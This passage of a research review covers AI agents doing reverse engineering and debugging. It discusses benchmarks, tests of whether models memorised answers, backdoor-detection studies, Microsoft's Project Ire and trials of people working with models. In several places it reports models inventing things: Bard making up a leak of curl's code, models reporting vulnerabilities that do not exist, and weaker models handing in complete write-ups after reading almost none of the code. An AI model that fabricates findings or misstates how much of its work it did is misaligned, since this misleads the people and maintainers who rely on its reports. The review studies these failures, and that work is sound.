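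In solved runs, the agent typically moved from reading code to writing a solver, while in failed runs it repeated earlier commands and analyzed the whole program again. This difference between solved and failed runs held for all nine models. On the harder puzzles, GPT-5 redid the whole-program analysis 9.6 times per run, compared with 1.4 times for Opus 4.7. Repetition may be a symptom of being stuck rather than the cause, but it is still a useful warning sign. Elapsed time is another, since about 70% of all solves took less than two minutes and failed runs lasted six to eight times as long as solved ones.

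Prompts that made the model reason before each action, or reflect after a failed attempt, cut the repeated analysis to about a third. On the harder puzzles, each of four models scored 7 to 12 points higher with its best prompt than with the default. Choosing the best of three alternative prompts after seeing the results somewhat overstates these gains.

### Four recurring weaknesses

Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, looked more closely at why agents fail. They gave three agents 24 puzzles from contests held in 2025, with up to three attempts each. Claude Code solved 63%, OpenAI's Codex CLI 58% and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro 79%. Two people then read the logs of the failures separately, agreed on labels and arrived at four weaknesses:

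- Training bias, where the agent expects the code to resemble common examples and misjudges anything unusual.
- Over-trust in observations, where it treats a tool's output or its own early guess as fact.
- Context limitation, where it loses track of earlier evidence during a long run.
- Plan persistence, where it keeps to a method that has repeatedly failed.

Agents made their clearest mistakes when they trusted tool output too much. In one puzzle, the decompiler's output suggested that a function checked the input. The function never ran, but several agents analyzed it and derived a "solution" from it. Unlike a model that misreads a correct value in a crash dump, these agents correctly read misleading output. Testing the answer on the program would expose the error, but agents tended to explain away contradictory evidence.

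Having a decompiler made little difference because the agents mostly read the processor instructions directly. Claude Code solved 15 puzzles with a decompiler and 17 without one, and Codex CLI solved 14 either way.

The agents and the human contestants mostly struggled with the same puzzles, with some exceptions. All three agents solved a program that hid a well-known kind of pipe puzzle, which only 2.1% of the human teams had solved. All three failed on a program that ran on a modified version of an open-source tool. Human players looked up the tool's original source code and found what had changed, while the agents proceeded as if the tool were unmodified.

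### Did the model remember the answer?

Players publish their solutions to old puzzles, so a model may have read the answer during training. Benkraouda and colleagues tested for this in two ways.

They first gave models only a puzzle's description, without the program, and asked for the flag. Opus 4.7 reproduced two of the 27 picoCTF flags (7.4%) exactly, which it is very unlikely to have guessed. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each got at least four consecutive characters right for 25.9% of the picoCTF flags. These partial matches are weaker evidence, since a model might produce one by guessing from the description. On NYU-CTF, no model reproduced a whole flag, and none partially matched more than 3.3% of the flags.

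They then took puzzles that a model had already solved, changed the name or reworded the description, and ran the model again. On picoCTF, the solve rate fell by at most 5 points. On NYU-CTF, Opus 4.7's solve rate fell by 7.7 points with either change. Codex's fell by 18.8 points with a new name and 12.5 with a reworded description, and GPT-5's fell by 30 and 25 points respectively.

The researchers conclude that memory and real analysis both contribute. But the second test probably overstates how much the models depend on names and descriptions. It included only puzzles the model had solved in a single earlier attempt, and an agent that succeeds once won't always succeed again. Rerunning the unchanged puzzles would have shown how much of the drop was chance.

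Newer, stronger models may have been trained on even more published solutions. The surest way to rule out memorization is to test models on programs that have never been public.

### Programs that no model has seen

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes SRE-Bench, a benchmark released in August 2026. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing from scratch its 19 programs, which average about 16,900 lines each. They compiled these in different ways to make 262 versions, each with six automatically graded tasks. The programs cover network protocols, games, file formats, malware and firmware (the software built into a device).

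In the file-format tasks, the agent receives a program that can compress files but not restore them, and has to write the decompressor. In the malware tasks, it studies a harmless imitation of malware and writes a cleanup tool. The tool must undo everything the malware did without damaging the user's files, so one that deletes everything scores zero.

The table gives results for some of the models in their public form, with their usual safeguards. The averages leave out versions that produced no gradable result, for example because the model refused.

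| Model | Versions graded | Average score (of 6) | All six tasks solved | Cost per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 82.3% | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 31.5% | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 26.9% | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 12.5% | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 3.8% | $17.80 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0% | $26.60 |

The project page for *SRE-Bench*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, still lists 31.5% as the best rate of full solutions. GPT-6 Astra has since more than doubled that rate at about a third of Sol's cost. But Astra often refused on security grounds, and none of its results for games or firmware could be counted. Its rate of full solutions across all 262 versions was lower, at 57%.

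Access to tools doesn't explain the differences in scores. According to Vals AI, which hosts the public ranking (*SRE Bench*, 2026), agents used disassemblers and decompilers in nearly every run, whether they scored well or badly. Spending more on a version didn't raise the score either, and the most expensive runs were mostly failures on protected programs.

Protections are changes that make a program harder to inspect without altering its behavior. Companies use them to guard their products, and criminals use them to hide malware. Spence and colleagues tested models on the same programs with and without protections. Adding protections lowered Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's score fell by only 0.10, but its cost per point rose to 1.5 times what it had been.

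The four weakest models lost 50–71% of their score when the symbols were removed. Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 lost 10–15%, and Astra lost nothing. Weaker models seem to rely heavily on names to understand a program. Compiler optimization, which makes the work much harder for people, barely affected the strongest models.

The researchers also ran some models without safeguards or spending limits. Astra solved 88.0% of the versions on the first attempt and 99.2% in at least one of four attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% and 98.1%. Sol's first-attempt rate rose from 5.8% at medium reasoning effort to about 56% at the maximum. In Reveree, by contrast, Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with more reasoning effort. The limit that Benkraouda and colleagues found may therefore apply only to those models or small puzzles, not to reverse engineering in general.

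The 99.2% figure should be interpreted with care, because an analyst with four different answers has no private grader to pick the right one. Astra had both successes and failures on 69 of the 262 versions, and Spence and colleagues didn't test whether a model could tell the successes from the failures.

### Do puzzles stand in for real work?

Benkraouda and colleagues argue that puzzles can substitute for real work because solving them takes the same core skills, a computer can check the answer, and researchers can alter a puzzle without making it harder. They accept that puzzles are smaller than real software and lack the open-ended goals of a real investigation.

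A high score on tiny programs is evidently a poor predictor of how a model will do on much longer ones. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave three models twelve newly written puzzle programs of 17 to 54 lines, with five minutes and three submissions for each. GPT-5.5 solved 11, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. On SRE-Bench, where the programs are several hundred times as long, GPT-5.5 fully solved only ten of 262 versions, even with up to six hours for each.

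The same models did worse on eight public puzzles, solving three, two and one respectively, even though solutions may be online. Some failures had little to do with understanding the program. Agents sometimes found the code that checked the answer but kept exploring until time ran out. When the task was to compute a valid serial number for any username, some wrote a script that worked only for the example they had seen.

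Spence and colleagues tried to separate the effects of program size and familiarity by giving Sol and GPT-5.5 three compression programs, each compiled in eight ways. The first was new but had only about 1,100 lines, and the second was a widely used public program with about 200 lines changed. Both models solved all eight versions of these two programs, usually in about ten minutes and for a few dollars or less. The third was a large, newly written program from SRE-Bench. Sol solved seven of its eight versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, at ten to thirty times the cost. A program can therefore be easy because it is small or because the model has seen most of it before. However, all three were compression programs, and the large one may also use more difficult algorithms.

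SRE-Bench is closer to real work but also has limits. It has only nineteen programs, and commercial software can run to millions of lines. The developers keep the programs private so that models can't learn them, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting the tasks. Like the puzzles, the tasks all have definite answers that a computer can check. An analyst deciding whether a file is malicious often has no such check, and may have to conclude that there is nothing to find.

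### Counting false alarms

For the BinaryAudit benchmark, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, added backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to get in) to open-source network programs. They compiled the programs, removed the symbols and asked agents to find the function containing the backdoor. In February 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 49% of these tasks. The backdoors were fairly obvious, and a skilled person could have spotted them without much trouble. BinaryAudit also includes programs with no backdoor.

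On clean programs, the models reported a problem 28% of the time. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro claimed that a server would run any text a user typed into one of its settings, but the source code showed that the server only accepted a number there.

Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake with dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses. The added backdoor ran any command that arrived in a certain network message. The model found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but decided that this was probably dnsmasq's normal feature for running scripts, without checking where the command came from. The model's knowledge of dnsmasq seems to have hurt by giving it an innocent explanation.

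In larger programs, agents were often poor at choosing where to look. They read functions at random, searched for suspicious words or used up their context window on harmless libraries. Grabowski and colleagues think a good analyst would start with the code that handles outside input.

The later ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows that a model can raise fewer false alarms without finding far fewer backdoors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of the clean programs. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest effort setting, found 46% and raised no false alarms. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so zero false alarms can't establish that the rate is low enough for practical use. Grabowski and colleagues would want a rate below 0.001%, because most software is safe.

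Microsoft tested its Project Ire agent on real malware. The agent receives a file with no information about its origin and decides whether the file is malicious (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* gives results for two sets of files. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the system flags.

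| Test files | Precision | Recall | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard cases | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

Project Ire's hard cases were files that Microsoft's other automated systems couldn't classify, all created after the models' training ended. It missed about three-quarters of the malware among them, but most of the files it flagged as malicious were malware.

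Precision depends on the share of test files that are malicious. Microsoft doesn't report that share, but its three figures for the hard cases are consistent only if slightly more than half of the files were malicious. If 100 of 10,000 files were malicious, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the system would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 396 of the 9,900 clean files. About 6% of its alarms would be correct. Results from a set of suspicious files therefore can't predict how the system would perform on every file on a computer.

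Since no automatic test can confirm a verdict, Project Ire records the evidence behind each claim so that an analyst can check it. A separate validator compares the final report with this evidence and with statements from human experts. Microsoft's current project page, *Project Ire*, gives the system's rule as "stop at the evidence boundary rather than overclaim." In one test, the system correctly identified a program that shut down antivirus software, but it mistook one function for a defense against debuggers. The validator marked that claim as unsupported, and the developers later traced the mistake to the decompiler's rules and corrected those rules.

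## What people gain from the help, and how it misleads them

Most of the results so far are scores for a model working alone. A person who reads the model's answers or asks it questions may do better than the model, or worse than they would without help.

### Novices, experts and two small programs

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled trial of people working with language models on compiled code. They recruited 24 self-described experts, who averaged six years of experience, and 24 self-described novices, who averaged two. Each person studied two programs of 26 functions, with a model's help on one of them, chosen at random. The programs were RPC, a server with its own encrypted protocol, and Secrets, which stored encrypted files for several users.

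Participants had to explain in writing how someone could read a protected file. They could read the code in the disassembler IDA Pro but couldn't run it. When the assistant was switched on, they could right-click a function to ask for a summary, better names or a list of vulnerabilities, or type a question into a chat box. The assistant used 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Each write-up could earn up to eight points, seven of them for particular facts such as the encryption method. Basque and colleagues divided the points earned by the minutes spent to get an understanding rate. Novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute with a model, a 98% gain when calculated from the unrounded rates. Experts' rate barely changed.

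With help, the novices' rate no longer differed significantly from the experts', but a test on groups this small can miss a real gap. The rate also favors people who stop early. Someone who gave up after ten minutes with one point would score 0.10, above the experts' average of 0.08.

Experts worked through four functions containing standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, more than twice as fast with a model, but took at least three times as long on two functions with custom logic. The models' names for functions followed the same pattern. They were right for 85% of the standard algorithms, compared with 66% for people, and for 57% of the other functions, compared with 65% for people. The second difference could be due to chance.

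With help, experts also ended up with an average of 84 labels (recovered names, types and comments) instead of 54, and novices with 67 instead of 41. People who added more labels by hand understood the program better, but the number the model added made no difference to understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to a hypothesis. Alternatively, people who already understand a program may find it easier to name things.

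A fifth of the write-ups (20 of 96) contained a wrong description, and these were split evenly between people with and without a model. Using a model didn't make mistakes more common, but it did add a new kind. Three people reported a buffer overflow in RPC that did not exist, each after the model had suggested it, and they spent more than three times the average time on the functions concerned. People who more often asked the model to find vulnerabilities scored lower overall, although people who are lost may be more likely to ask.

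### When the model does as well alone

Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, later tested nine models on the same two programs without human help. They gave the models access to IDA Pro and ran each one five times per program. They then compared the scores, now out of seven, with those of the ten people who had the highest understanding rates on each program.

| | RPC | Secrets |
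|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Other 28 people in the middle | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The three strongest models took about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. Basque and colleagues had already published the programs, so newer models might have seen them in training. Real software is also usually far larger. Still, the 2024 result that experts gain little from a model's help probably doesn't hold for models like these. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with people using such models.

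Weaker models can write a complete report after looking at almost none of the code it describes. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made at most two useful tool calls before handing in a full write-up.

### Trials in debugging

Trials of people debugging with a model are mostly small, and their results conflict. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 25 programmers had two hours to repair nine faulty programs in the language Eiffel. Ten could consult GPT-4o mini, and the other 15 had no AI. A proof-checking program determined whether each repair was correct, a much stricter test than running a few examples.

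The group without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong repairs. The AI group did better among less experienced programmers but worse among experienced ones, and nobody with the model solved the hardest task. In recordings of the sessions, the researchers saw what they call hallucination loops, in which the model proposed a plausible repair, the checker rejected it, and the programmer kept trying variations on the same wrong idea. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, and all four volunteers who failed to show up had been assigned to the AI group. The model, GPT-4o mini, was weak even in 2025.

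Clearer error messages don't always lead to better repairs. Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, asked 103 people to fix one short Python program each. Some saw Python's own error message, and others saw a version rewritten by a small model. People found the rewritten messages clearer, particularly the short ones, but the researchers found no significant improvement in the share of programs fixed or the time taken.

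The trial could easily have missed a real gain, though. Among the more skilled participants, with only about 20 in each group, 68% succeeded with the standard message, 82% with a short rewrite and 90% with a longer one. For one of the four programs, Python's message pointed to the wrong line. Two of six skilled people fixed that program with the standard message, and nine of eleven did with a rewrite that named the right line. Rewriting may help most when the original message points to where the program crashed instead of to the cause.

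In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), people with a model and a search engine finished 32 of 43 attempts to debug database queries, while people with only a search engine finished five of 16. But nine of those 32 finished queries were wrong. The researchers didn't compare correctness between the groups because the design was unbalanced.

The remaining evidence is thinner still:

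- In *Time Travel* (2025), seven developers used a model to find the past code change that had introduced a bug. They reported 45.6% less debugging time.
- In the pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), eight doctoral students patched security flaws in 13.8 minutes on average with a model and 15.6 without. Their patches passed the tests 50% and 56% of the time.
- *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review, describes a trial in which people using ChatGPT wrote better code on algorithm and library tasks than people using the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, but did worse at debugging.

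### Test failures at Westermo

Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, runs automatic tests on its devices every night. When a test fails, an engineer searches the logs of several devices to find out whether the fault lies in the product, the test software or the test setup. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 do this search and write a report with a root cause, a confidence level, the supporting log lines and suggested next steps. They built one version with a single agent and another in which a coordinating agent divided the work among four specialist agents.

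For each of two real failures, six practitioners rated one report from the single-agent version and one from the team version. They preferred the single agent's report for the first failure and the team's report for the second. Their marks for correctness, usefulness and trust ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. In a group discussion afterwards, most of them saw no systematic difference between the two versions.

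The researchers also ran each version 30 times on each failure, 120 runs in all. The single agent took about 40 seconds and cost about 7 cents per report, compared with 130 seconds and 15 cents for the team. It also reached the same conclusion more consistently. To measure consistency, another model grouped the 30 reports by similar conclusions, and the researchers divided the size of the largest group by 30. If 24 reports blamed the same cable, the score would be 0.8, whether or not the cable was faulty.

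Jansson and colleagues had no independently confirmed cause for either failure and didn't time engineers doing the work by hand, so their study can't show how often the reports were right or whether they saved time. Its most useful finding is that practitioners valued the log lines, which gave them somewhere to start even when they rejected the stated cause. They weren't sure how to interpret the confidence level, and wrong timestamps sometimes made the quoted lines hard to find. One worried that if the agent called something normal, "you might not even think about looking there."

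### A true trace with an invented story

Suppose a model explains the `print_label` crash. It reproduces the stack trace correctly, notes that RCX was 0, and then says that another thread had deleted the customer record a moment earlier. The trace and the register value are accurate, but nothing in the trace concerns another thread. The actual cause was that the lookup had found no match. An experienced reader would question the claim about a second thread, but the accurate details make it more believable to someone who can't interpret the trace.

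*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that people sometimes follow wrong automated advice and sometimes miss problems that the system didn't flag, which is what the Westermo engineer feared. Explanations can make people rely on the system too much, but they reduce overreliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the task alone. Checking whether RCX was 0 takes one command, but checking a claim that other code corrupted memory an hour earlier may take as long as the original diagnosis.

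### False reports sent to curl

curl is a widely used open-source program for transferring data over networks. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written for years about false security reports that people produce with language models.

An early one arrived in the fall of 2023, after Stenberg had announced that curl would soon publish the details of a serious vulnerability, CVE-2023-38545. Stenberg recounts in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that, the day before publication, a user reported that the code changes for it had already leaked onto the internet. According to Stenberg, the user had asked Google's chatbot Bard to find a vulnerability, and Bard had made up the leak. The report combined a real CVE number and a plausible date with an invented event, much like the `print_label` story.

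Later reports invented more technical details. In *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg describes nonexistent vulnerabilities, made-up function names, and false alarms about ordinary C functions such as `strcpy`, which copies text. *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone*, a post about one fake report, explains that such reports work because they look convincing at a glance, especially to a non-expert, though they are vague about how to reproduce the problem.

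Some honest reporters use a model to improve their English, so a maintainer can't dismiss a well-written report on style alone, and someone has to check each claim against the code. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. At two reports a week, that is roughly one real vulnerability every ten weeks. Much of the rest was also worthless, but Stenberg couldn't tell whether a model had written it.

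Stenberg works on curl full time, but the rest of the security team does not. In RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, he said the reports had become longer, more complicated and worse, so the team was spending more hours on them and learning less.

In May 2025 Stenberg announced that curl would ban anyone who sent such reports (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Reporters also had to say whether they had used AI, and those who had could expect follow-up questions to check that they understood the problem. Stenberg added that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help. The false reports kept coming, and the project later stopped paying rewards for reported vulnerabilities.

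By April 2026 Stenberg was seeing less junk and many reports that were "really good", according to a quote Willison published, though reading them now took hours a day. Better models have reduced the number of made-up findings but not the work of checking reports.

### Which checks have evidence behind them

Engineers recommend several ways to catch a false explanation, but few of them have been through a controlled test.

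Keeping the raw output beside each claim lets a reader compare the model's statement with the debugger output or log. The Westermo practitioners wanted direct links from each report to the logs. The research on over-reliance suggests that this should help by making checking easier, but Jansson and colleagues didn't measure whether it led to fewer wrong conclusions.

If another thread had deleted the customer record, the lookup would first have returned a valid pointer. Printing the return value in the caller's frame would test that prediction. Cloudflare's engineers likewise insist on a reproducer before they believe a diagnosis. In Huang and colleagues' trial, the proof checker reliably rejected bad repairs but didn't stop people from pursuing the wrong idea. The researchers advise giving the model the checker's output, asking for only the changed lines, reviewing them, and starting over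 when the attempts aren't making progress. They based this advice on watching the sessions and didn't test it on a new group.

Asking a second model is quick, but both models may make the same mistake. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes a student who tried it under time pressure and found that the models "kept giving similar answers". This is only one person's account, and a second model could still be useful when it disagrees with the first. Agreement is weaker evidence than a test on the program, for the same reason that Westermo's consistency score doesn't measure correctness.

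Mark Williamson, chief technology officer of the debugging company Undo, argues in SE Radio's *Mark Williamson on AI-Assisted Debugging* that models need something true to correct them when they hallucinate, such as a compiler that rejects invalid code. He is arguing from experience, and Undo sells debugging tools. DebugHarness's gains on memory errors give his argument some support, though there the model worked without a person.

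In *Who's the Leader?* (2025), novices who used ChatGPT to carry out their own debugging plan generally did better than those who asked it what to do. The novices with their own plan may have been better at debugging to begin with.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding before seeing the answer reduced over-reliance in experiments on other kinds of decisions. Basque and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. Nine of their ten best performers with a model asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it, and the ten best asked roughly half as many questions per function as the ten worst. But they usually asked for a summary of one function, not a solution to the whole puzzle, and people who chose a name themselves after getting a summary tended to understand the code better. An analyst could use the model to get through unfamiliar code quickly, then write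 down a suspected cause before asking for the model's. Nobody seems to have tested this order of work in debugging.
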